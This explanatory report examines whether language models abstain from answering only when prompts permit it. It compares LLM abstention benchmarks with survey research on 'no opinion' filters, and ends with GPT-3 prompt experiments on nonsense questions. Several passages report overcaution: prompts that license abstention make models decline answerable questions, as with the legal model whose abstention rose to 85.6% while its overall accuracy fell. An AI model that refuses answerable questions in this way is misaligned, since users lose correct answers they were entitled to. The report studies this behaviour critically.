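# Whether language models abstain only when explicitly given permission to

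## What counts as abstaining, and what counts as permission

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give confident answers to questions they have no way of answering. They can also abstain, or decline to give a definite answer. Whether they do depends partly on the prompt, the text that a user or developer sends to the model. Many models guess when the prompt contains only the question, and abstain far more often when it also includes permission to abstain. Similarly, more people decline to answer a survey question when "no opinion" is an option. Whether models abstain only with permission, or just more often with it, affects how far people can trust their answers to questions asked without it.

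A model might invent a date when one user asks "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" but admit ignorance when another user asks the same question and adds "If you don't know, say so." Its training is the same in both cases, so it has the same information about the birthday. This one question can't establish why the answers differ. Something in the model may have registered the ignorance both times, but the first prompt did not bring it out. Or the added sentence may make "I don't know" a more likely reply to any question, including those the model could have answered.

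Permission does not always work either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports giving DeepSeek-V3, an open model, a prompt similar to the second one. It asked for the birthday "If you know", in the form DD-MM. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. However, the permission was weak, and the required format left no obvious way to write "I don't know".

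### Abstention and its grounds

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query. It treats abstention as a spectrum, from a flat "I don't know" (full abstention) to "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." (partial abstention). *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), a test built from 20 datasets, also counts replies that ask for a missing detail or correct a mistake in the question. For example, a model abstains if it replies "Leopards don't have wings" when asked whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. This report uses the term in this broad sense: saying "I don't know", choosing an "unknown" option where the prompt offers one, or pointing out that the question cannot be answered.

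A definition this broad needs a judge to apply it, usually another language model. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 88% of a sample of replies. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared two ways of grading 240 replies as correct, wrong or abstaining. A language model agreed with the checked labels on 97% of the replies, while a mechanical rule that looked for set phrases and known answers agreed on 84%. Differences of a few points between studies may therefore come from the grading.

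A model can have several grounds for abstaining:

- It lacks the fact. Kalai's birthday has a definite answer, which another model might have learned.
- The question has no answer yet, or none that anyone knows. AbstentionBench includes "Which country will host 2050 Olympics?"
- Information is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues give the case of an owner who asks how much prednisone a dog needs at 5 mg per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight.
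- A premise is false. Asked when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, the small open model OLMo 7B replied that Orwell began it in 1938 and finished it in 1939.

AbstentionBench adds questions of taste, questions whose answers have changed since training, and questions whose intent is unclear. Most such categories describe the question, so they don't depend on which model is being tested. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) objects that they leave out why a particular model cannot answer. The objection matters most for missing facts. A researcher can label the leopard question once for all models, but has to test each model separately to find out whether it has learned a given birthday. Researchers usually do this by forcing an answer and grading it, which counts lucky guesses as knowledge.

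Multiple-choice tests often create another, artificial reason to abstain by removing the right answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) replaces it with another wrong one and keeps an option to abstain. The question is still answerable, so a model might know the right answer and still have to abstain because it isn't listed.

Wen and colleagues count refusing a harmful request as abstaining. In their scheme, a system abstains if the question is not answerable enough, if the model's confidence is too low, or if the exchange conflicts too much with human values. Kirichenko and colleagues leave out safety refusals, which is the better choice for this question. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may have the answer, so permission to say "I don't know" is irrelevant to its refusal.

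### Degrees of permission

Permission is anything in the prompt that tells the model it may abstain. Prompts in the literature range from forbidding abstention to threatening the model over its mistakes. In order of explicitness:

1. Forced choice. The prompt rules abstention out, as in Kalai and colleagues' suggested wording "Make your best guess even if you are unsure".
2. A silent prompt, which neither mentions abstention nor forbids it.
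3. An extra answer option. "I don't know" or "Cannot be determined" joins the list of choices, without comment.
4. A sentence allowing "I don't know". Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, advises them to "Explicitly give Claude permission to admit uncertainty".
5. An instruction saying when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing text placed before the user's question, that tells the model not to guess when the evidence is insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question is underspecified or makes incorrect assumptions.
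6. A stated penalty or confidence target. The prompt sets a price on wrong answers, or a level of confidence below which the model should abstain.

The labels that studies give their prompts can be misleading. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) call their baseline prompt "standard", but every question in it includes an "I Don't Know/None of the above" option, which already gives the model permission to abstain. Anthropic's sample sentence goes beyond permission to instruction, because it tells the model what to say if it is unsure. Even when a user's prompt doesn't mention abstaining, the chatbot's maker may have added a system prompt that does.

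The later degrees both permit the model to abstain and urge it to. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tells models that abstaining "is allowed by the scoring rule", but also that wrong answers lose points and that they should choose whatever maximizes their expected score. At the extreme, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a clause in which the user claims to face prison and fines if the model makes mistakes. If abstention rises under a prompt like that, the permission may explain little of the increase.

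Madhusudhan and colleagues offered an "I don't know" option throughout, so their results show how much urging can increase abstention beyond permission alone. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on multiple-choice questions about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India. Half of the questions had no correct answer among the choices. With the option alone, the model abstained on 33% of that half. Adding a clause that warned of the consequences of errors raised this to 51%, and an extreme version of the clause raised it to 62%. Across the three prompts, accuracy on the answerable half fell from 48% to 43% to 38%. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that read images, likewise attributes the gain from an abstention prompt on one benchmark to models becoming more cautious overall rather than abstaining selectively.

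Adding an instruction or a penalty to a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining tests more than permission. A cleaner comparison adds only an option to abstain or a neutral sentence permitting it. But models can choose an option simply because it is there. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to ordinary questions for which it was never correct. On a set of school science questions, one small untuned model chose it 7% of the time. A small model trained on preferences between pairs of answers chose it 87% of the time, and its accuracy fell by 49 points.

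More explicit permission is not necessarily more effective, either. Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of small open models with a prompt that told them to abstain when their chance of being right was below 75%. They abstained on 20% of questions on average, and on 91% when the prompt had one more line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". That line contains no encouragement to abstain and works much like an added answer option.

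Wording also matters within a single degree of permission, so testing one prompt per degree gives weak evidence about that degree. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a confidence-target prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the target reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% when the target was 100%. *CLEAR* (2026), a medical study, varies the added answer option among "None of the above", which rejects the listed answers, "I don't know", which admits uncertainty, and "I need assistance", which asks for help.

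### Measuring the difference

The correct abstention rate, which many papers call abstention recall, is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. The false abstention rate is the share of questions calling for an answer on which the model abstains. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that abstains on every question scores 100% on both.

Wen and colleagues' formula for over-conservativeness counts every abstention on an answerable question as an error, a case where the model should have answered, even if its answer would have been wrong. On hard but answerable questions, some of these abstentions are sensible.

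Abstention is calibrated if it becomes more likely as the model's chance of being right falls. A model that correctly names 95% of national capitals and 40% of small-town mayors should decline questions about mayors more often. A high abstention rate does not show that abstention is calibrated. In Moon's experiment, once the prompt included the line naming "I abstain", raising the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% changed average abstention by less than one point. At the higher threshold, a model following the rule would have also declined every question where its confidence was between 50% and 90%.

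The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's abstention rate when the prompt permits abstaining and its rate on the same questions when the prompt doesn't mention it. The gap is best calculated separately for questions that call for abstention and those that do not. For example, if a model can answer 60 of 100 questions, the gap would be calculated once for those 60 and once for the 40 it cannot answer.

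| Invented example | Silent prompt | With permission |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on the 40 it cannot answer | 8 (20%) | 28 (70%) |
| Abstains on the 60 it can answer | 1 (1.7%) | 3 (5%) |
| Right answers | 59 | 57 |
| Wrong answers | 32 | 12 |

Permission to abstain raises correct abstention by 50 points and false abstention by about 3 points. It removes 20 wrong answers, but also two right ones.

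Total abstentions could rise from 9 questions to 31 without the model getting any better at choosing which questions to abstain on. Suppose that, with permission, it abstained on 17 of the 40 questions it would get wrong if it answered, and on 14 of the 60 it would get right. Both abstention rates would have risen by about 22 percentage points. The model would give 46 right answers and 23 wrong ones, so a third of its answers would be wrong, hardly better than the 35% under the silent prompt.

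*The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) tested SaulLM, a model specialized in law, on legal questions with and without an instruction to abstain when unsure. The instruction raised its abstention rate from 0.1% to 85.6%. Under the most lenient grading, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 61% to 68%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 61% to 10%.

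*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) provides real data to compare with the invented table. It contains 1,404 pairs of simulated physics tests for models that can watch video. One test in each pair shows enough to answer the question. In the other, a wall hides the crucial moment, the clip stops too early, or the question asks for something the video cannot reveal. One prompt did not mention abstention; another told the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. With the second prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct abstention rose from 30% to 83% and its false abstention from 1.5% to 4.2%. GPT-5 Mini's correct abstention rose from 3% to 34%, while its false abstention stayed under 1%. For Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, correct abstention rose by 33 points and false abstention by 23. All of these gaps partly reflect urging, since the second prompt instructed the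 models to abstain rather than only permitting it.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that models abstain only when given permission could mean that they never abstain unless the prompt allows it (the strong reading), or that they abstain much less without permission than with it (the weak reading). Anthropic's advice to developers assumes something like the weak reading. Its guide says that allowing "I don't know" can "drastically reduce false information", which suggests that models don't already abstain whenever they should.

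The strong claim would be refuted if models steadily abstained on questions that call for it, well above their false abstention rate, when the prompt does not mention abstention. Pramono and colleagues have already found this. Under such a prompt, all 16 of their models abstained on some unanswerable items, from 3% for GPT-5 Mini to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each abstained more often on these than on answerable items. The strong claim is therefore false as a universal statement, but it can be nearly true for a given model and type of question. GPT-5 Mini, for example, abstained on 0.3% of the videos with a hidden crucial moment and on none of those that stopped too early.

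The weak claim is harder to refute because "much less" has no agreed size, though "less than half as often" seems a fair reading. A small gap between abstention with and without permission, across many models and wordings, would count against the claim. The gap may be small because a model abstains properly whether or not the prompt mentions it, or because it keeps guessing even when told it doesn't have to, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. A large gap matched by an equal rise in false abstention would not refute the weak claim, since the model would still abstain much less without permission. But it would remove the reason for thinking that permission brings out an existing ability to distinguish questions the model can answer from those it can't.

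## What survey researchers learned from offering a no-opinion answer

Survey researchers encountered a similar problem with people long before there were chatbots. Some people say "no opinion" only when a questionnaire offers it. Some of them may not have an opinion and would otherwise have made one up. Others may have one but find it easier not to work it out.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

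In March 1947 the magazine *Tide* published a survey by Sam Gill, research director of an American marketing firm. One question asked about the Metallic Metals Act, which did not exist. People were asked which of four statements came closest to their opinion of it: it would be a good move for the United States, it would be good but should be left to the individual states, it was fine for foreign countries but unnecessary at home, or it had no value at all. Gill reported that 70% of respondents had an opinion on the act.

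The famous figure is weak evidence. The article didn't report the size or makeup of the sample, or how hard the interviewers pressed for an answer. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later looked for documentation of the study, found none, and concluded that it was an anecdote. Even if the 70% is accurate, none of the four statements allowed people to say they had never heard of the act.

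Better evidence came from split-ballot experiments, in which researchers divide a sample at random and give each half a different wording of the same question. Because the split is random, a large difference between the halves' answers must come from the wording.

In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had invented. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research, reports that 33% took a side. In *Public Opinion and Public Ignorance* (1980), Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but obscure bills, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, and between 26% and 31% gave an opinion. Both teams gave other respondents a version with a filter, an explicit chance to say they had no opinion, and only about one in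 ten of these respondents gave an opinion.

The invented act is a cleaner test because Bishop's team knew that nobody could have heard of it, whereas Schuman and Presser had to assume that the people who answered had never heard of the bills. Everyone asked about the invented act should have abstained. About 67% of the Cincinnati respondents did so without an invitation and about 90% with one, an elicitation gap of roughly 23 points. The strong claim therefore fails for people too, since most of them abstained unprompted. The filter did not eliminate the problem, as about a tenth of respondents still gave an opinion after hearing that they didn't need to have one.

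British surveys have produced lower figures. YouGov repeated the question about the Public Affairs Act, and Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 18% gave an opinion, with 9% for repeal and 9% against. In 2006 Ipsos MORI asked people in Britain how far they supported a fictitious Monetary Control Bill or a fictitious Agricultural Trade Bill, and only 15% and 11% respectively took a side. The British may be readier to admit ignorance, but the low figures could also reflect the answer card, which included "neither support nor oppose". Between a fifth and a quarter of respondents chose that answer. A middle answer lets people avoid taking a side without admitting that they know nothing, so it can work as a weak filter even though it doesn't mention abstaining.

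### Non-attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse had already given a reason to expect that people without an opinion would state one anyway. The University of Michigan's election study interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and asked them the same policy questions each time. The overall split of opinion hardly changed, but individuals' answers did. The correlation between a person's answers two years apart was only about 0.3 to 0.5. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation would have been weaker over four years than over two, but it was typically just as high. Converse concluded that many respondents had no view and picked an answer more or less at random, to hide their ignorance or oblige the interviewer. He called such answers non-attitudes.

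Converse's "black-and-white" model divides respondents into people who never change their minds and people who in effect flip a coin at each interview. Coin-flippers change sides half the time, so if 30% of a sample switched sides between 1956 and 1958, the model implies that 60% were flipping coins. The other half of the coin-flippers gave the same answer twice by chance, and their answers can't be distinguished from those of people with real opinions.

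The 1960 interviews allow a test of the model. If it is right, the switchers' answers in 1958 and 1960 should be uncorrelated. The other 70% of the sample consists of 40% with real opinions and 30% who are coin-flippers that happened to repeat their answer. If the two sides are about equally popular, their correlation should be about 40/70, or 0.57. These percentages are invented, but Converse ran this kind of check on the real ones. The model almost perfectly predicted the correlations on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and it came fairly close on the other questions.

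Critics blamed the questions instead. Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews in 1975 and argued that most of the instability came from questions too imprecise to get steady answers from people with steady views. Smith doubts that there is a sharp line between having no attitude and having one that is poorly measured. He describes a continuum from no attitude, through loose and changeable ones, to settled opinions.

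Fictitious questions rule out one side of that dispute, since nobody can have a steady view of an act that does not exist. But they are also evidence against the idea that people answer at random. According to Smith, a few people confuse the act with a real one, some choose blindly to avoid saying "don't know", and many guess what the act must be about and then answer sensibly about their guess. Respondents seem to have taken the Monetary Control Act, a real bill about bank regulation, for a program against inflation, and supported it because they supported such programs.

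The Ipsos MORI survey found a similar pattern. Labour voters were more likely than others to support the invented Agricultural Trade Bill, perhaps because they thought it was about aid and debt relief for poor countries. Respondents who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on the survey's two invented bills, and may have felt they ought to have one. Those who did better on a short political quiz were less likely to give an opinion on at least one of the two.

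Made-up answers can be coherent, and even predictable, without being based on any knowledge of the subject, which matters when interpreting language models' answers. OLMo 7B's dates for when Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, for example, are a reasonable answer if the question is taken at face value.

### Why the option reduces opinions

The traditional explanation is that a no-opinion option relieves pressure on people who have no opinion by showing them that the interviewer will accept that answer. Asking someone a question in ordinary conversation implies that they can answer it. Hippler and Schwarz (1988), in *"No Opinion"-Filters*, point out that this makes "I have no opinion" an illegitimate reply unless the question indicates otherwise. Respondents also tend to assume that they must choose one of the answers offered.

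Differences by education provide some support for this. On ordinary survey questions, Americans who did not finish high school typically fail to give an answer two or three times as often as those who went to college. But on the obscure and fictitious acts, the less educated gave opinions more often. Smith, in *Educated Don't Knows*, suggests that they may have been under more pressure to hide what looked like ignorance of a real issue, though they may also have been more confused or more willing to guess at a meaning. When the question added "or do you not have an opinion", the difference between the two groups shrank to less than two points on all three acts. That is what one would expect if the option removed a pressure that the less educated felt more strongly.

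Bishop and colleagues returned to the subject in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (1986), using three issues. People who gave opinions on them also tended to answer more of the survey's other questions. So the experiments partly measure a general readiness to answer, which differs between people whatever the topic.

The rival explanation is satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. To answer an opinion question properly, people have to interpret it, search their memories, combine what they find into a judgment and match that judgment to one of the answers. A tired or bored respondent can skip most of this work by choosing "no opinion", which looks respectable. If many people do that, offering the option removes real opinions from the survey along with invented ones.

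Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested the two accounts in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), using nine experiments in three household surveys. Respondents chose the no-opinion option more often if they had less education, answered in secret rather than aloud, or put little effort into their answers. They also chose it more often on questions late in the survey.

Some of this evidence fits both explanations. People with less schooling may choose "no opinion" because thinking about the question is harder for them, or because they have fewer opinions on public policy. Answering secretly makes it easier to be lazy, but also less embarrassing to admit ignorance. The effects of effort and of a question's place in the survey are harder to explain with the traditional account. For example, respondents have less patience at the end of an interview, but about as many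 opinions as they had at the beginning.

Krosnick and colleagues also found that leaving out the no-opinion option brought in more answers without lowering their overall quality on two measures. Answers were no less consistent from one interview to the next, and no less responsive to changes in the question that ought to matter to someone with a real view. If the option mainly screened out people with nothing to report, leaving it out should have lowered both measures by letting those people's made-up answers into the data. The researchers concluded that offering the option may prevent surveys from recording some meaningful opinions.

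This is consistent with the experiments on fictitious laws, because the questions were different. Nobody has a real opinion about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, so every extra "no opinion" is an improvement. On a real issue, most people have at least a leaning. This difference is easy to miss when someone reports only how much the option raised abstention. Smith's review mentions a 1978 experiment in which Americans placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, and 4.7% said "don't know" without the option and 22.4% with it. The increase of nearly 18 points could have come from people who had no place on the scale and had been hiding it, or from people who found the option a convenient way to avoid an awkward question, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell which.

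Some people also say "don't know" because they are torn between the alternatives, which neither explanation covers. The 1956 election study recorded "no opinion" separately from "not sure, it depends". Across 15 questions, about 60% of the people who took no side had no opinion, and 34% were unsure or thought it depended. In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers classed 45% of the don't-knows as ambivalent. The ambivalent people may have thought about the issue more than many of those who answered.

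### How the wording of the filter matters

Survey researchers distinguish two main kinds of filter. A quasi-filter adds "no opinion" to the list of answers. A full filter is a separate question beforehand about whether the respondent has an opinion. Full filters generally produce more abstention, and "Have you thought enough about this to have an opinion?" produces more than "Do you have an opinion on this?". If filters worked only by making "no opinion" an acceptable reply, all of these wordings should produce similar rates of abstention.

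Hippler and Schwarz proposed that strong filters also discourage people by leading them to expect a difficult task. They showed 320 students at the University of Illinois a controversial statement, such as that the Russians were basically trying to get along with America. Some students saw no filter, and the others saw one of three kinds. All the students estimated how many further questions they would get on the topic, how hard those questions would be, and how likely they were to know enough to answer them.

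| Students' average expectations | No filter | Quasi-filter | Weak full filter | Strong full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of further questions | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Difficulty (higher is harder) | 6.2 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| Having the knowledge needed (higher is likelier) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

A smaller experiment with business students in Mannheim, on the treatment of terminally ill patients, found the same tendency. The strong full filter led students to expect six further questions, compared with four for the weak one.

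In a third experiment, a telephone survey of 336 adults in Mannheim, Hippler and Schwarz asked how harmful horror videos were to teenagers. Without a filter, 3% volunteered that they had no opinion. Asking people first whether they had an opinion on the issue (a weak filter) raised this to 7%, and asking whether they had thought much about it (a strong filter) raised it to 25%. The interviewers then asked everyone the question anyway, and all of those who had just said they had no opinion answered it.

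The answers of these 35 people suggest that most of them had some view. Of the 35, 29% called the videos very harmful, 37% harmful, 31% somewhat harmful and 3% not at all harmful. If they had chosen at random, about nine people would have given each answer, but only one chose "not at all harmful". Still, 35 people is a small number, and someone with no view might also avoid the most unusual answer. Among the people who had not claimed to lack an opinion, 56% said "very harmful" and only 9% "somewhat harmful". Hippler and Schwarz suspect that people in the minority wanted to avoid a string of questions about their position. People with milder views may also be less inclined to count them as opinions.

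Either way, people who answer "no opinion" to a strong filter often mean that they don't have enough of an opinion to meet the standard the filter seems to set. The 3%, 7% and 25% therefore reflect different standards, rather than more and less accurate measurements of one group of people without opinions. Likewise, telling a language model to answer only if certain sets a stricter standard than adding an "I don't know" option, so more abstention under that instruction doesn't necessarily show more ignorance.

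### Questions with right answers

Researchers can't check opinions against a correct answer, so they can judge them only indirectly, by their consistency or pattern. Factual questions allow a direct check and are closer to what people ask language models. People also answer the two kinds of question differently. In a Gallup survey that Smith describes, 96% of respondents had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was, but 25% admitted they did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time, and another 8% got it wrong. Smith's explanation is that people can expose their ignorance by guessing wrong about a fact, but don't run that risk when they give an opinion.

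For many years political scientists encouraged survey respondents to admit when they didn't know the answer to a factual question about politics. In *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter recommended telling respondents beforehand that many people don't know the answers and that they should just say so if they don't. This is a strong form of permission because it also reassures respondents that not knowing is common.

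Jeffery Mondak argued in a series of papers, including *Developing Valid Knowledge Scales* (2001), that offering a "don't know" answer makes a knowledge test measure willingness to guess as well as knowledge. Suppose two people each know the answers to four out of ten questions, and every question has three choices. One says "don't know" to the other six and scores four. The other guesses and scores six on average. A researcher would conclude that the second person knew 50% more than the first, although they know the same amount.

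Guessing distorts comparisons between groups if one group does it more. Mondak and Mary Anderson, in *The Knowledge Gap* (2004), examined the finding that American men score higher than women on political knowledge tests. Women said "don't know" more often, and such differences in how people responded accounted for about half of the gap in scores. Mondak recommended discouraging "don't know" and randomly assigning any that remained to the listed answers, so that everyone would have the same chance of gaining points by luck.

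He also argued that "don't know" hides partial knowledge, since people who are fairly sure of an answer may still decline to give it. If so, tests that encourage abstention make the public look more ignorant than it is. Robert Luskin and John Bullock disputed this in *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"* (2011), using experiments in two national surveys. Discouraging "don't know" on multiple-choice questions did produce many more right answers, but most of the increase came from lucky guesses. If 30% of people stop saying "don't know" to a question with three choices and guess blindly instead, the share of right answers rises by ten points though nobody knows more. On open-ended questions, where a guess is much less likely to be right, the increase was real but small.

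In *An Experiment on the Measurement of Political Knowledge in Surveys* (2008), Patrick Sturgis, Nick Allum and Patten Smith asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess. The guesses were no better than chance.

The evidence favors Luskin and Bullock on the amount of hidden knowledge, but it doesn't refute Mondak's objection about comparisons. In the example of the two test-takers, the scores were misleading even though the unanswered questions concealed no knowledge. A ranking of language models could mislead in the same way if it gave points for right answers and none for wrong answers or abstentions. A model that guessed freely would then rank above an equally knowledgeable one that didn't.

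These findings also seem inconsistent with those on horror videos, where people who claimed to have no opinion apparently did have something to report. The most likely reason is that a leaning is enough to answer an opinion question but not a factual one. Someone who vaguely dislikes violent films can honestly answer that they are harmful, but someone with only a vague feeling about which party controls the Senate doesn't know the answer.

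### Free and forced reports

Whether a person should give a doubtful answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how bad a mistake would be. The psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith built a theory of memory reports around this choice in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (1996). In their account, a person asked a question finds the best available answer, estimates the chance that it is right, and gives it only if the estimate is above a threshold. They call the estimating "monitoring" and the decision to answer or withhold "control".

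To separate these steps, they asked the same people general-knowledge questions twice. In the first round, a forced report, participants had to answer every question, guessing where necessary, and rate their confidence in each answer. In the second, a free report, they could skip questions. They won money for right answers and lost money for wrong ones. Some participants lost as much for a wrong answer as they won for a right one, and others lost ten times as much. With equal stakes, answering makes money on average if the chance of being right is above one half. With the larger penalty, the chance has to be above 10/11, or about 91%.

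People's confidence in an answer predicted very closely whether they chose to give it. When they could abstain, a larger share of the answers they gave was right than when they had to answer every question, but they gave fewer right answers in total because some of those they withheld were correct. The tenfold penalty made them even more selective. Participants could therefore use permission to abstain, and how they used it depended on the penalty for an error.

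The benefit depended on how well people could judge whether their answers were right. In another experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith used misleading questions, which many people confidently get wrong. For example, some people are certain that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Participants still relied on their confidence to decide which answers to give, but it no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so being free to withhold answers did little for their accuracy. Instructing SaulLM, the legal model, to abstain when unsure helped similarly little.

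In experiments published in 1994, Koriat and Goldsmith compared the effect of being free to abstain with the effect of the question's format. Some participants recalled answers and others picked them from a list, and only some in each group could abstain. People who picked from a list got more answers right, but the share of their answers that was right depended mainly on whether they could abstain. Many earlier comparisons had confused the two effects, because recall tests usually let people leave blanks and multiple-choice tests usually didn't.

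In this design, anyone who withholds an answer must also answer the same question, so researchers can see whether abstaining avoided a mistake or withheld a correct answer, which they mostly could not do with the surveys.

### Where the comparison with models holds and where it fails

The most transferable lesson from the human experiments is that a rise in abstention doesn't by itself show why people abstained. They may be ignorant, half-informed or uninterested. This reasoning doesn't depend on how people think, so it applies equally to models.

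Percentages are harder to compare between people and models. The 67% abstention rate on the Public Affairs Act is the share of people who abstained on one question, while each of the lower unprompted rates that Pramono and colleagues found for video models is the share of many questions on which one model abstained. These figures therefore don't show that people are more candid than models.

Language models have no obvious counterpart to the social pressure that survey respondents feel. A model has no interviewer to impress and loses no standing by looking ignorant. But it learns from text written by people, who generally follow the rule that a question deserves an answer, and it could reproduce that habit without the embarrassment that helps sustain it in people. The traditional explanation of the filter effect might then apply only partly to models. Permission would still signal that "I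 don't know" is acceptable, but it would not relieve any discomfort.

Satisficing applies less well to language models than to survey respondents. Respondents get tired, which is why a question's position in the interview matters. A model that receives each question in a new conversation hasn't answered any earlier ones, and choosing "Unknown" from a list takes about as much computation as choosing any other answer, unless the model reasons at length first. If models choose an offered "Unknown" on questions they could answer, the cause can't be fatigue.

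The largest difference between survey respondents and language models is training. People learn when to admit ignorance over many years and from many sources, and an interviewer can change that habit only slightly. A developer can change how readily a model abstains for all of its users at once. The developer may also have trained the model on examples in which a phrase such as "if you don't know, say so" comes before an admission of ignorance. The phrase could then prompt the model to admit ignorance even when it has the answer. Survey respondents can also react to a filter without considering what they know, for example when they are bored, but nobody has trained them to do so.

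Models are easier to test than people. Someone who has just told an interviewer that they have no opinion on horror videos will remember that when asked again, and may adjust the second answer to fit the first. A researcher can ask a model the same question with and without a no-opinion option in separate conversations, so neither answer affects the other.

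## The view that models can tell when to abstain but wait to be told

This view closely parallels the traditional explanation of survey filters. On this view, a model can already distinguish many of the questions it can answer from those it can't, but it treats every question as requiring an answer unless the prompt indicates otherwise. Permission makes "I don't know" an acceptable reply without improving the model's ability to tell these questions apart. If this view is right, developers can prevent many confident wrong answers by adding one sentence to a prompt.

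The view combines two claims that need separate evidence. If models can tell when to abstain, permission should make them abstain more, mainly on the questions that call for it. If they lack only permission, they should answer those same questions when the prompt doesn't mention abstention, and adding a sentence that merely allows it should be enough to make them abstain.

### GPT-3 and "yo be real"

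The view goes back to July 2020, when OpenAI had given a limited number of people access to GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3 had learned from internet text only to predict what comes next. To get it to answer questions, Kevin Lacker (2020), in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, began each session with OpenAI's default question-answering prompt, a list of five factual questions with their answers. GPT-3 went on to answer a lot of obscure trivia correctly. But it also replied that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

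GPT-3 named Queen Elizabeth I when asked who was president of the United States in 1600. Lacker thought such answers were good guesses in a sense, because the people named had held power over something connected with the later United States. Survey respondents guessed in a similar way when they assumed the Monetary Control Act was a program against inflation. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 wasn't quite able to call a question nonsense or say it didn't know, though he added that a different prompt could change its behavior drastically.

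Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter that the opening text has to state what the AI can and can't do. He wrote that GPT-3 wasn't trying to be right and that "it's trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do". All five sample questions in Lacker's prompt had straight answers, so another straight answer was the natural continuation. Cammarata wrote a new introduction about "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then began to reject nonsense questions.

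Cammarata had tried only a few prompts and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti ran a larger test in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). He gave GPT-3 the same introduction with 13 worked examples. It replied "yo be real" to 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The only nonsense question it answered was how to calculate the volume of a square. It also made some fairly fine distinctions, rejecting a question about how many kidneys a pencil has but answering correctly that a chicken has two eyes.

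The errors show what GPT-3 picked up from the examples. It first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. After Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions to the prompt, GPT-3 answered correctly, and the question counts among the 29. GPT-3 also rejected sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples. One example asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?". Sabeti tried eight such questions, separate from the 36, and GPT-3 rejected six.

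Nobody could have answered ten of the 36 sensible questions. GPT-3 answered five of these, saying for example that the Yankees will win the World Series in 2055, and Sabeti scored the answers as successes because the questions make sense. The five it rejected, including a request for the password to Larry Page's email, were scored as errors, even though abstaining was the better reply. GPT-3 answered 24 of the other 26 sensible questions.

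The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. His prompt told GPT-3 to answer a question if it could, reply "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but it couldn't answer, and reply "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense. Out of roughly 25 questions, GPT-3 called some meaningful ones nonsense, such as whether there are as many muses as planets. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It answered seven questions, five of them correctly. Davis judged that it told the three kinds of question apart better than chance, but not reliably.

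Davis also repeated some of the questions with an earlier prompt that offered only an answer or "yo be real". GPT-3 never said "I don't know" under that prompt, and it gave wrong answers to the questions where it had said so before. This result is more favorable to the view than Davis's overall verdict. The questions were easy for a person, but if GPT-3 got them wrong whenever it had to answer, "I don't know" was the right reply for it.

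All of these prompts warned GPT-3 that some questions would be nonsense, which makes nonsense easier to detect. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so without a warning a model would need strong evidence before treating a question as nonsense. After a warning, a weak cue such as an odd pair of words might be enough. GPT-3's success at sorting a mixed batch therefore doesn't show that it had detected anything wrong with Lacker's questions.

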